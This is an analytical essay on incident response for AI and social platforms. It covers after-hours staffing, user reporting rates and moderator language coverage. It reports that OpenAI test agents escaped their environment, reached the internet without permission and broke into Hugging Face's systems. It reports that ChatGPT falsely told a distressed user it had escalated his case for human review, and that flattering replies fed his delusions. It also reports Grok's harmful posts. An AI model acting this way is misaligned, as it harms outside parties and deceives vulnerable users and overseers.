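Ordinary alerts follow a different pattern. ITPro's *Cyber professionals are losing sleep over late night attacks* reports that the security company Arctic Wolf records 51% of alerts after hours and about 15% on weekends. Both shares are well below what they would be if alerts were spread evenly across the week, although ITPro presents them as evidence of how much happens at night. Presumably people at work set off many alerts themselves, for example by logging in from a new place. A manager who staffed nights in proportion to the number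 of alerts would have too few people on duty when the worst attacks came.

An attacker who strikes at 3 a.m. on Sunday has often been inside the network since the middle of the week. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) reports that attackers in Sophos's cases took a median of 3.4 hours to reach the system that controls who can log in to what, while defenders took a median of three days to notice the intrusion. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time to notice was 14 days, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Three days is longer than a closed weekend, and two weeks normally include ten working days, so many of these organizations had staff at work who missed an attacker already inside the network.

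### Faults that keep no schedule

How much of this applies to an AI company depends on what causes its problems. A fraud ring that learns when reviewers go home can schedule its work around them, but faulty updates and personal crises aren't timed to avoid reviewers. The case for weekend cover is still strong for these problems, because most hours of the week fall outside working hours. If serious incidents were spread evenly across the week, about 76% would begin outside a 40-hour schedule, so a company that found this percentage would have no evidence that nights and weekends are especially dangerous.

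People in health care have argued over a similar question for years. Studies in several countries have found that patients admitted to the hospital on a weekend are more likely to die than those admitted during the week. In England, the government cited this "weekend effect" in the mid-2010s when it pressed for more doctors to work weekends. Critics replied that weekend patients are sicker on average, because people with milder problems wait until Monday and hospitals admit fewer of them, so their death rate could be higher even if their care were just as good. Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect comes from staffing.

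An AI company could easily misread its own records in the same way. Suppose its weekend incidents appear to do twice as much harm, on average, as its weekday ones. Slow responses may be the cause. But if nobody logs minor problems on weekends, the weekend records will contain mostly serious ones, and the average harm will look worse however fast the response was. Another possible explanation is that people use the chatbot differently on weekends, perhaps more for companionship and less for work.

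The company could learn more by adding weekend reviewers to some randomly chosen products for a few months and leaving the rest unchanged. If incidents in the first group ended sooner and did less harm, the reviewers would be the most likely explanation.

### Grok's bad weeks

Grok answers questions publicly on X, so its failures are easier to date than those of a private chatbot. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, 2025, around midday in Johannesburg, someone changed Grok's instructions without xAI's authorization. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts, including, as Teslarati reported, a question about HBO changing its name.

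X users noticed the same day. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that Grok appeared to be working normally the next day. It adds that users were also the first to spot a change in February, when an xAI engineer told Grok to censor posts accusing Elon Musk of spreading misinformation.

The May incident does not clearly show that a night shift would have helped, even though the change was made at night. An office that opened at nine would have been empty for less than six hours after the change. Without the times of the first complaint and the repair, it is impossible to say how much of the delay came from the night and how much from the working day that followed. A night shift would also have had to notice the problem, which xAI's automated systems evidently had not stopped.

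It is unclear whether the round-the-clock monitoring team that xAI promised afterward ever started work. Teslarati's summary describes it as "now in place," but the company statement in the same article says only that xAI was "putting in place" such a team.

The next big failure came within eight weeks. xAI's engineers had changed Grok's instructions by July 4, a Friday and a public holiday, according to an article in the National Law Review that draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. They told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were "well substantiated," and removed a line telling it to research deeply before answering partisan questions. The article dates an update to that Sunday. By Tuesday, July 8, Grok was posting antisemitic comments, calling itself "MechaHitler" and giving users detailed instructions for attacking a Minnesota lawyer in his home. xAI temporarily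 shut the chatbot down.

A holiday weekend is a poor time to change what a chatbot may say about politics, since fewer people are around to see the result. But this failure came to a head on a Tuesday, when xAI's offices were presumably open. The article does not mention the monitoring team that xAI had promised in May. Either xAI had not yet set up the team, or the team failed to prevent a worldwide scandal.

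Over the next New Year holiday, users got Grok to make sexualized images of real people, and many of the images appeared openly on X. Complaints were widespread in the first days of January 2026, but xAI began to restrict the feature only in the second week. By then the company already knew what a night shift could have reported.

### Agents that work through the weekend

A chatbot mostly acts when a person writes to it, but an AI agent, which carries out a long task by itself, can continue after everyone has gone home. If it goes wrong on Friday evening, it may take thousands of further actions before anyone returns.

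In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were part of an internal test rather than a product on sale, but they harmed an outside company, and the dates are unusually well documented.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack ran from Thursday, July 9, to Monday, July 13, and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. That is an average of nearly 150 an hour over five days. At that rate, an agent could take more than 9,000 actions while an office is closed for a 64-hour weekend.

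Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week," so the agents had been active for about four days or more before Hugging Face recognized the attack. Over the weekend, they had spread through several internal systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker.

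OpenAI took longer to discover what its own agents were doing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation placed the start of the main attack on July 8, a day earlier than Hugging Face did. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert about unusual account activity came on Sunday, July 19. OpenAI found evidence on Monday that its agents were responsible and told the public on Tuesday.

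That Sunday alert came 11 days after the attack began, and eight of those days were ordinary working days. Better weekend cover at OpenAI might have shortened the delay, but a lack of weekend staff cannot explain most of it. The company's technical report points to a different gap, in the research environment where the agents were running. Some safeguards were switched off there so that the tests would show what the models could do. OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

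OpenAI had also received an earlier warning on a weekend, and people had responded to it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on Saturday, June 27. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, another internal team had seen an agent use the same message board and agents reach the internet without permission.

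The on-call system did much of what it was supposed to do that Saturday. The tool raised the alarm, and the people who investigated it found the agents. The decision they then made, 11 days before the main attack began, looks wrong in hindsight. OpenAI says some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

A company can choose when its agents run, though it can't choose when a chatbot user will be in distress. It could schedule its riskiest tests for hours when the people who understand them are at work, and have the agents stop on Friday evening unless someone has agreed to watch them. It could also have an alert automatically pause the test until the person on call decides to restart it. False alarms would waste some computing time, but a tired engineer on a Saturday could then put off a doubtful case until Monday without leaving the agents running.

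## How many affected people report a problem

A reviewer on duty at 3 a.m. can only review faults that have been flagged. When classifiers miss a fault, the company often first learns of it from a user's complaint, but most people who encounter a fault never complain. The reporting rate, the share of affected people who tell the company, largely determines how many people experience a failure before the company learns of it.

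If a fraction r of affected people report a problem, and a company opens an incident once it has k reports of the same problem, then on average k/r people will have run into it by then. With a reporting rate of 1% and a threshold of five reports, that is 500 people.

The number can be much higher by chance. If each affected person independently has a probability r of reporting the problem, the chance that none of n people reports it is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 100 people at a reporting rate of 1%, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To be 95% sure of getting its five reports, the company would have to wait until a little over 900 people had encountered the fault.

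The delay depends on traffic. If a fault affects 100 people an hour worldwide, it reaches 500 people in five hours. If the company counts reports separately for a language in which the fault affects two people an hour, reaching 500 people in that language takes 250 hours, or more than ten days.

| Reporting rate | Average number affected before five reports | Chance that none of 100 people reports | Time at 100 people an hour | Time at 2 people an hour |
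|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 90% | 50 hours | 104 days |
| 1% | 500 | 37% | 5 hours | 10 days |
| 6% | 83 | 0.2% | 50 minutes | 42 hours |
| 12% | 42 | almost zero | 25 minutes | 21 hours |

Pooling reports across languages removes most of the difference, provided that someone recognizes that a complaint in Tamil describes the same fault as four in English. Pooling can't help when the fault occurs in only one language, but the company could lower its threshold there. If it investigated every report in the small language, the average wait at a 1% rate would fall from ten days to about two. It would also investigate more false alarms, though not many, because the language has few reports.

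The last three rows of the table are close to rates that people have measured, on Instagram, in medicine and among British children.

### Side effects that go unreported

Drug regulators rely heavily on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected side effects once a medicine is on sale. To find out how many go unreported, researchers search intensively for side effects in a group of patients, then check how many were reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%.

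Serious harm does not reliably produce more reports. In five studies of general practice, a median of 95% of all adverse drug reactions and 80% of serious ones went unreported, but in five hospital studies the median was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which the national reporting program had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin peel away. Yet at a single Australian center, 71.6% of severe skin reactions led to a report, so local habits seem to matter a great deal.

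Newer estimates are not much different. *Application of global trigger tool* cites reporting rates of 9% to 15%. In *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, Alatawi and Hansen (2017) divided the number of reports by an estimate of how much patients used each drug, then compared the result with the known frequency of each side effect. For statins, the share of cases reported ranged from roughly 0.01% to 44%, depending on the side effect.

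All these rates depend on the true number of cases, which is hard to know even in medicine. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders*, compared British reports with hospital records for 20 types of drug reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of recorded hospital cases. A figure above 100% means that either the hospital records missed some cases or the two sources counted different things.

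The 6% figure should not be applied to chatbots, although the method behind it is more applicable. Much of this research concerns health professionals, who must first suspect the drug and then fill out a form about someone else's illness. A ChatGPT user can press a thumbs-down button in a second, but a user sinking into a delusion lacks a doctor's training in recognizing harm.

### A button that most people know about

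Instagram is a closer comparison, since its users can report a post with a few taps. Arturo Bejar, who had once led user safety at Facebook and had returned as a consultant, warned Mark Zuckerberg and other executives by email that very few users reported bad experiences (*Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences*, Bejar, 2021). He wrote that 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. Of those, 1% reported it, and 2% of the reports led to the removal of the content, which is two removals for every 10,000 people with a bad experience.

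Bejar drew on Meta's internal surveys. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the most detailed one, which asked almost 240,000 users about 22 kinds of harm in the summer of 2021. The sample was random, according to an internal Meta document reproduced by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity.

That survey is very large, but "bad experience" is a broad term. Bejar's example was a stranger telling his daughter to "get back to the kitchen" under a post about cars. The comment upset her deeply but broke no rule. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that well over 90% of the issues people had reported in his earlier years at Facebook did not technically violate its policies. Some of the 99% who did not report may have judged, correctly, that Instagram would do nothing.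 Survey figures can also change. Meta's researchers first found that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in a week, then revised the figure to 13%.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found a higher rate among children. In its *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), 12% of 11- to 17-year-olds who had seen harmful content in the past four weeks said they had reported it, 15% said they had told an adult, and nearly half said they had ignored it or scrolled past. Ofcom's *Wave 2 survey Technical Report* explains that researchers reached the 852 children who answered through an online panel of adults. Children whose parents join survey panels may not be typical, and some may have wrongly remembered reporting something they only meant to report.

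Much of the gap between 1% and 12% probably comes from differences in the questions. Ofcom gave children a list of serious categories, such as bullying and hateful content, and followed up on one particular kind, whereas Meta's figure covers anything a user found bad. It is also unclear from Bejar's email whether the 1% came from survey answers or from Instagram's records. Both figures may overstate how often chatbot users would report subtle harm, because social media users generally have another person to be angry with.

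### Why people stay silent

Many people do not know how to report a problem. Ofcom found that 87% of children had heard of reporting tools, yet not knowing how to report was still the most common reason for not reporting harmful content, cited by 27%. In ten of the 13 studies reviewed in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023), patients also failed to report because they did not recognize the reaction or did not know that they could or should report it. The share giving such reasons ranged from 10.8% to 72.6%.

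Better wording can help people finish a report. According to research slides released with Bejar's email, 13- and 14-year-olds disliked the word "report", which suggested authority and trouble, and preferred "This post is a problem." His team rebuilt the reporting questions around what had happened and how the teenager felt. Among teenagers of that age who started the questions, the share who finished rose from 11% to 82%, even though the new version had more steps. These figures don't show whether more of the affected teenagers came forward.

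Others know how to report but expect nothing to come of it. A 14-year-old boy told Ofcom that a friend had reported something on TikTok and the same content was back a few days later, so "there's no point reporting stuff." Of the children who had reported harmful content, 27% said the service had taken it down. Costa and colleagues found that some patients gave similar reasons for not reporting, including the lack of response to earlier reports.

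Some groups are also more likely to report problems than others. In three of the studies that Costa and colleagues reviewed, better-educated patients were more likely to report, and one study found the same for city dwellers. If chatbot users behave similarly, a company that ranks problems by the number of complaints will tend to fix those of better-educated users and city dwellers first.

Harmful chatbot conversations are a harder problem because users can value them and so have no reason to complain. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes research in which users' delusions grew as chatbots answered grandiose or paranoid ideas with affirmation and endless reassurance.

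Some users hide the problem from the company. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, a man in upstate New York who became convinced that ChatGPT was alive. He spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI. "I was trying to keep this a secret from the OpenAI people," he said, because they might shut it down. He recognized his own delusion only when he read a newspaper article about another man's.

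People who come out of a delusion may be too ashamed to report it. Sometimes a relative or friend sees the harm most clearly, but has no account to complain from and has never seen the conversation.

No AI company appears to have published a reporting rate for harms like these, and the available counts are poor substitutes. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission had received seven complaints alleging that chatbots caused or amplified delusions and paranoia. The Human Line, a support group for people with such experiences and their families, has about 200 members. OpenAI estimates that 560,000 weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The share of those users who report a problem can't be calculated from the group's membership, because many members are relatives, some used other chatbots, and joining a support group is different from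 telling OpenAI.

### Allan Brooks tries to report ChatGPT

The man in the article was Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, shortly after OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering model, he asked ChatGPT a question about pi. The conversation drifted to the nature of mathematics, and ChatGPT told him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks objected that he hadn't graduated from high school, ChatGPT answered that this gave him a unique perspective.

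A ChatGPT user came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption, that he had found a message from aliens and that ChatGPT was sentient. He warned government authorities in Canada and the United States of nonexistent security threats. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, puts the exchange at 300 hours over about three weeks, or around 14 hours a day. He began to doubt his beliefs when none of the authorities replied, and Google's chatbot, Gemini, eventually told him that the story was impossible.

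Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, got Brooks's permission to read the whole exchange. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes Brooks's attempt to report it. Brooks first told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now." When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT insisted it was, and a few hours later it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident."

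ChatGPT had made all of this up. It cannot send a conversation to a human reviewer or detect whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged one. The claims were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether ChatGPT had acquired the ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

A user who believed what ChatGPT said would have stopped there, thinking OpenAI knew. Adler mentions another distressed man, whom police killed in April 2025, who had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

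Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing a "severe psychological impact" and offering full transcripts. After he exchanged messages with an automated screener, OpenAI explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. Brooks replied that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked for the Trust & Safety or legal team. The reply was a generic message about chatbots getting facts wrong, which encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote again and attached files of excerpts, but OpenAI still did not engage with the details.

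Adler then ran the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and published earlier that year. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his "uniqueness." Adler concluded that anyone at OpenAI using these tools would have seen the warning signs. He told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop."

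The high percentages come from one conversation that Adler already knew had gone badly. To be useful as an alarm, the classifiers would also have to flag far fewer messages in ordinary friendly chats, or reviewers would soon ignore the flags. Still, a run of high scores across 300 hours is much easier to spot than a single flagged message, and OpenAI could have tested this on its own data. The company told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

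Brooks's experience shows why k/r underestimates the number of people affected. A report counts only if someone understands it, so if staff recognize a share s of the reports they receive, the number becomes k/(r × s). If they recognize one report in five, the number in the earlier example rises from 500 to 2,500.

When people report makes a bigger difference. Brooks could not report the delusion until he had stopped believing it. Suppose a fault affects 100 people an hour, and everyone who reports it does so three weeks after it affects them. The company would get its fifth report after three weeks and five hours, when the fault would already have affected about 50,000 people.

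### When complaints work

Some failures are reported almost immediately because so many people encounter them. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot in a week, each encounters a fault once, and only one in 100,000 complains. The company would get five complaints for every 500,000 people affected. About three million people would encounter the fault each hour, so the first five complaints would arrive in roughly ten minutes.

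Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had no deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Complaints still came right away, because a small minority of users who found the flattery absurd was enough to produce them.

Public failures are also easier to detect because people other than the victim can report them. If 1,000 people see a chatbot's offensive post and 1% of them complain, the post produces ten complaints. In May 2025, X users noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa within hours. If Grok had made the same remarks in private chats, only one person would have seen each of them.

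Publicity also eventually helped Brooks reach people whom a complaints form had not. He told his story to *The New York Times*, and James recognized himself in it and joined the support group that Brooks had helped to found. A company that waits for five similar reports before investigating would have set aside Brooks's single detailed account, so a fixed threshold makes little sense for severe harm. Any credible report that a chatbot has encouraged a delusion should lead someone to read the conversation.

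### Measuring the rate

A company can estimate its own reporting rate with the method drug researchers use. Reviewers would read a random sample of conversations, identify the users who encountered a particular fault, and check how many of them had complained. If three of 300 affected users had complained, the estimated rate would be 1%.

With only three complaints, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the company opens an incident after five reports, it would expect between 170 and 2,400 people to encounter the fault first. Most decisions that depend on the rate don't require a more precise estimate, because even at the favorable end, a company relying on complaints would expect 170 people to encounter dangerous medical advice before it opened an incident. It would also need a separate estimate for each kind of fault.

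## Languages and countries without reviewers

If nobody at a company can read a language, the company cannot measure its reporting rate in that language, answer complaints, check what a classifier has flagged or decide whether a threat is serious. The *Series Editor's Preface* to Janny Leung's book *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance* gives her estimate that most people have a first language that digital tools support poorly.

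### What it means to cover a language

A company that lists Tamil among the languages it covers may employ a fluent reader, have one on duty at that moment, give its staff machine translations, or use a model whose developer says it works in Tamil. These offer very different protection. A fluent reader who works office hours is away for most of the week. Machine translation is available at any hour but can turn a threat into nonsense. A model's list of languages is the weakest assurance. Nicholas and Bhatia's *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* describes how Meta, Google and others answered criticism of their work outside the US and Europe by deploying models they claimed could act on harmful posts in dozens of languages. Outsiders can't learn from such a claim how well the model works in any one language.

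Keeping a fluent reader on duty at all hours costs the most. Each seat takes 5.3 people to fill around the clock, so covering ten languages takes about 53. These people can't easily stand in for one another, because someone hired to read Estonian usually can't cover for a Tamil reader who is ill.

Covering different dialects requires more reviewers. TikTok at one point sorted Arabic-speaking countries into three groups with somewhat different rules, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology. A company that wanted a reviewer for each group at all hours would need about 16 people for Arabic alone.

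Staffing only the waking hours would be cheaper. Most Tamil speakers live in India and Sri Lanka, which share a time zone, so most Tamil conversations probably happen during the same 16 hours. Covering those hours every day takes about 3.5 people for Tamil and about 35 for ten similar languages. That would leave a gap from midnight to 8 a.m. in Chennai, when some people in distress are awake. The company could fill the gap with an on-call reader, woken only when a machine translation looked alarming.

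### Moderators per post

AI companies publish little about which languages their reviewers read, so the best numbers come from social media. According to the European Commission, very large platforms in the EU must report their moderation teams' linguistic expertise at least every six months. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) uses these reports to compare YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn. The researchers averaged the counts published between summer 2023 and fall 2024, recording a zero wherever a platform listed nobody for an official EU language.

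Raw counts of moderators can mislead, because people post far more in Spanish than in Estonian. Tonneau and colleagues therefore estimated the volume of content in each language on X and YouTube, using 375 million tweets and a random sample of about 26,000 videos. A program identified the language of each item, and the researchers corrected its results using native speakers' judgments. They then divided the number of moderators for each language by its volume of content and compared the result with that for English.

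YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least one moderator for nearly every official EU language, but X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had large gaps. The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that 16 million X users in the EU (14% of its users there) had no moderator for their national language. The same was true of 8 million LinkedIn users (16%) and 7 million Snapchat users (7%).

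The figure of 16 million for X is a count of people by country. In countries where X had no moderator for an official language, that language made up 31% of tweets on average, and presumably many of the other tweets were in English. The 16 million therefore include many people who mostly post in a language that somebody at X can read.

X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English. Among larger languages, Portuguese had 9% of that ratio and Arabic and Spanish had 7% each, or about two moderators per million posts. Only Bulgarian and German had more moderators per post than English. Bulgarian ranked high despite its tiny staff because so few people tweet in it. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian for 78 times as many posts.

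On YouTube, by contrast, most of the European languages covered had more moderators per video than English did. Spanish and Portuguese were exceptions, probably because most of their speakers live in Latin America. Languages spoken mainly in the Global South, which the researchers define to include Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, averaged 55% of the English level on YouTube and 7.5% on X. Difficulty hiring therefore can't fully explain the low ratios on X, since YouTube did much better in the same languages.

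English is a convenient basis for comparison but a poor standard because, as the researchers point out, nobody knows whether its 27 moderators per million posts are enough. Some languages may also need more moderators because they attract more scams or abuse. And the ratios are only as accurate as the platforms' counts, which have since changed in ways that are hard to explain by hiring.

### The counts for late 2025

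In February 2026, platforms published their first reports on a common EU template, covering July to December 2025. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati in Denmark's ministry of research and digital affairs, compiles the language counts for eight social networks. The table shows how many languages each platform covers and how many of those have at least six moderators, the minimum needed to keep one on duty around the clock. Facebook and Instagram share moderators, so they appear together as Meta.

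| Platform | EU languages with any moderator (of 24) | With at least six | Danish | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23 | 20 | 25 | 131 | 433 |
| YouTube | 23 | 21 | 24 | 136 | 255 |
| TikTok | 22 | 19 | 11 | 55 | 234 |
| Snapchat | 13 | 13 | 56 | 57 | 51 |
| LinkedIn | 12 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| X | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pinterest | 8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

No platform covers all 24 languages. Meta comes close, but it has only one Maltese, two Latvian and three Estonian speakers. X could keep someone on duty at all hours in at most five languages: English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. Its one Italian speaker, working full time, would be off duty for three-quarters of the week.

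The same center's earlier study, *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), used reports from 2023 and early 2024, when X had one Dutch speaker. X now reports none. TikTok's Danish speakers fell from 27 to 11, although the center estimates that 8- to 17-year-olds account for 43% of the time people in Denmark spend on TikTok. Snapchat's Danish speakers rose from 15 to 56, and it now has far more per Danish user than any of the others.

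These numbers may already be out of date. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* lists the end of August 2026 as the deadline for the next reports, which cover January to June. Snap, which owns Snapchat, also replaced its February report with a second version on April 1.

### What a headcount hides

Between the two Danish studies, Meta's Spanish-speaking moderators rose from 147 to 2,961 and its Portuguese speakers from 45 to 1,923. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, an audit of the new reports, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) note that Meta also uses its moderators in these languages for content outside the EU. Most of the increase may reflect a change in whom Meta counts, since it probably didn't hire twenty times as many Spanish speakers in two years. If so, the ratios for Spanish and Portuguese can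 change dramatically without any increase in the number of posts reviewed.

Meta lists fewer moderators for English (308) than for French (704), apparently because the English figure counts only those who work exclusively in English. Meta reported that this group made up 4% of its moderators, or about 308 of 7,704, and that all its moderators were proficient in English.

Other entries are wrong or unexplained. X reported 1,088 moderators proficient in English out of 1,059 in total. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do. Meta first reported six Danish speakers for late 2023 and later corrected this to 25.

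Even an accurate count doesn't show how much work people do in a language. The Danish center points out that few reports show whether moderators work full time or a few hours a month. Several platforms also outsource the work, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Someone who speaks Danish, Swedish and English can be counted under all three languages. Snapchat's language counts add up to 1,939, but it has 1,430 moderators, so some of its Danish speakers may spend most of their time on English posts.

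The new template improved the counts in one way, by including only people whose command of a language is at least upper-intermediate. That level is enough to follow a news story but may not be enough to understand a teenager's slang. The change also makes comparisons with earlier years risky, because some of the people no longer counted may still be working.

These reports are most useful where they list zero reviewers for a language. A platform with no Danish-speaking reviewers can't have a fluent person judge a Danish post unless it finds one elsewhere, whereas a count of 25 doesn't show how much attention Danish posts get.

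EU data also leave out most of the world's languages. The template covers only the EU's 24 official languages, so it omits Tamil and Amharic, and even Turkish and Catalan, which many people in the EU speak. It also doesn't cover how much people post in each language, so Tonneau and colleagues had to make their own estimates. Platforms log their moderation decisions in a separate EU database, but Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, found that the field for the content's language was optional and empty in about half the records. The only large services that filled it in were Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com, none of which is a social network.

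### Four languages outside Europe

The Center for Democracy & Technology's study of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua reached people the EU's figures don't cover. Four local partner organizations distributed its survey between April 2024 and March 2025. The center also interviewed 69 people and held roundtables with 39 experts in language technology. The Tamil part of the study had 147 survey respondents and 17 interviews, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation*.

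Most of the partners were digital rights groups, and the people they reached may be unusually interested in moderation, so the percentages may not represent all speakers of these languages. The interviews are more valuable because moderators rarely talk to outsiders about how they work.

About 67% of respondents had reported content to a platform at least once. This is much higher than the reporting rates on Instagram or among British children, but it can't be used as a rate per harmful experience. Tamil speakers were the most likely to say that platforms ignored their reports, and also the most likely to have had their own posts removed or restricted (58%, compared with 22% of Kiswahili speakers). Poor understanding of a language can lead a platform both to leave up abuse and to take down harmless posts.

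In interviews, former Quechua moderators described working from rules that had been translated twice, from English to Spanish and then to Quechua. Some harmful posts stayed up because a Quechua term had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no written rule. In the Tamil case, users complained that platforms didn't act on caste-based harassment, because rules written in the US did not mention caste. A policy lead at a US company said the team only considered tailoring enforcement to a language during a crisis or under government pressure.

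Moderators also described reviewing 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves roughly 30 to 40 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. A Tunisian moderator might have that long to judge a post in a Gulf dialect. Quechua varies even more, and people spell the same word in different ways.

Many posts don't fit neatly into one language. People write Tamil in Latin letters and mix it with English in the same sentence. Young Kenyans use Sheng, a form of Kiswahili whose vocabulary changes quickly. A company that employs a Kiswahili reader could still misread much of what young people in Nairobi write.

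In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) argue that the usual explanation for poor moderation in these languages, a shortage of text to train models on, is only partly right. They also blame companies' unwillingness to invest in markets that earn them little, and methods designed around English that suit other languages badly. Elswah also worked on the Center for Democracy & Technology's study, so the two works aren't independent. But their account fits what Tamil and Quechua speakers told the center about companies that had never consulted them.

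In Myanmar, hatred of the Rohingya minority spread on Facebook while the company had too few people who could understand Burmese. It hired more Burmese speakers after United Nations investigators publicly blamed social media for helping to fuel genocide. Facebook was later accused of overcorrecting and banning legitimate speech. Supporting a language also did not ensure that Facebook would understand a conflict between its speakers. In Ethiopia, it supported Amharic, the most widely used of the country's more than 70 languages, but failed to stop Amharic posts that attacked Oromo and Tigrayan people.

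### Judging a post in translation

A company without enough fluent readers can have staff judge machine translations, as social media companies already do. Tamil moderators told the Center for Democracy & Technology that they reviewed posts translated into English without being told the original language, and a representative of another company said the company sometimes translated Quechua into Spanish for review.

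In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (2025), Lien and Vishwanath tested how judging posts in translation can go wrong. They used four Mandarin posts from a leaked Facebook document and the English versions Facebook had got from Google Translate. One post was a pun meaning "You go die," which Google Translate had turned into "Monkey." Mandarin speakers in Taiwan read the originals, and English speakers in the US read the translations. Both groups judged whether each post broke a platform's rules on hate speech, violence and sexual content.

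Both groups also judged five harmless messages, such as a birthday greeting to a son. The researchers dropped anyone who thought two or more of these broke the rules, which left 175 of 274 English speakers and 88 of 100 Mandarin speakers.

The two groups differed significantly on three of the four posts. English speakers were less likely to object to "Monkey" and "thief" than Mandarin speakers were to object to the originals. The original of "thief" meant something closer to "devious woman." But English speakers were more likely to object to "Die loyal fans," a garbled version of a gibe about someone's supporters, so translation can create a threat as well as hide one.

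This is a small experiment, and its four posts came from a set that Facebook already considered borderline. The respondents were not trained moderators. More than a third of the English speakers failed the check with harmless messages, so some were probably not reading carefully. The groups also lived in different countries, and Americans and Taiwanese may disagree about an insult even with a perfect translation. A third group, of Americans reading the researchers' own translations, would have helped separate the effect of translation from that of country.

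Machine translation has also improved much since the leaked document was written in 2022. Language models can now often both translate a pun and explain it, so the experiment probably exaggerates how badly a reviewer would do today in Mandarin. It is less clear whether the improvement extends to Quechua, which has much less text to learn from. A company could find out by asking fluent readers to judge a sample of cases that other staff had decided from translations. Until then, it would be sensible to use translations for minor, reversible steps, such as showing someone a crisis line, and to find a fluent reader before banning an account.

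### The same language in another country

Someone who reads a language perfectly may still know too little about the place a message came from. Kenyans and Tanzanians both speak Kiswahili, but TikTok allowed Kenyan creators to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, and removed such posts from Tanzania. Companies that supply moderators in East Africa mostly hire Kenyans, because bringing in Tanzanians would require visas. As a result, most of the people judging Tanzanian posts are Kenyan.

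Mandarin has a similar mismatch. Lien and Vishwanath cite a Facebook manager who said that most reviewers of Mandarin posts worked in Singapore, while many of the posts came from Taiwan and Hong Kong. A reviewer in Singapore might not recognize a Taiwanese politician's nickname, and so could easily mistake a political joke for an attack on a private person.

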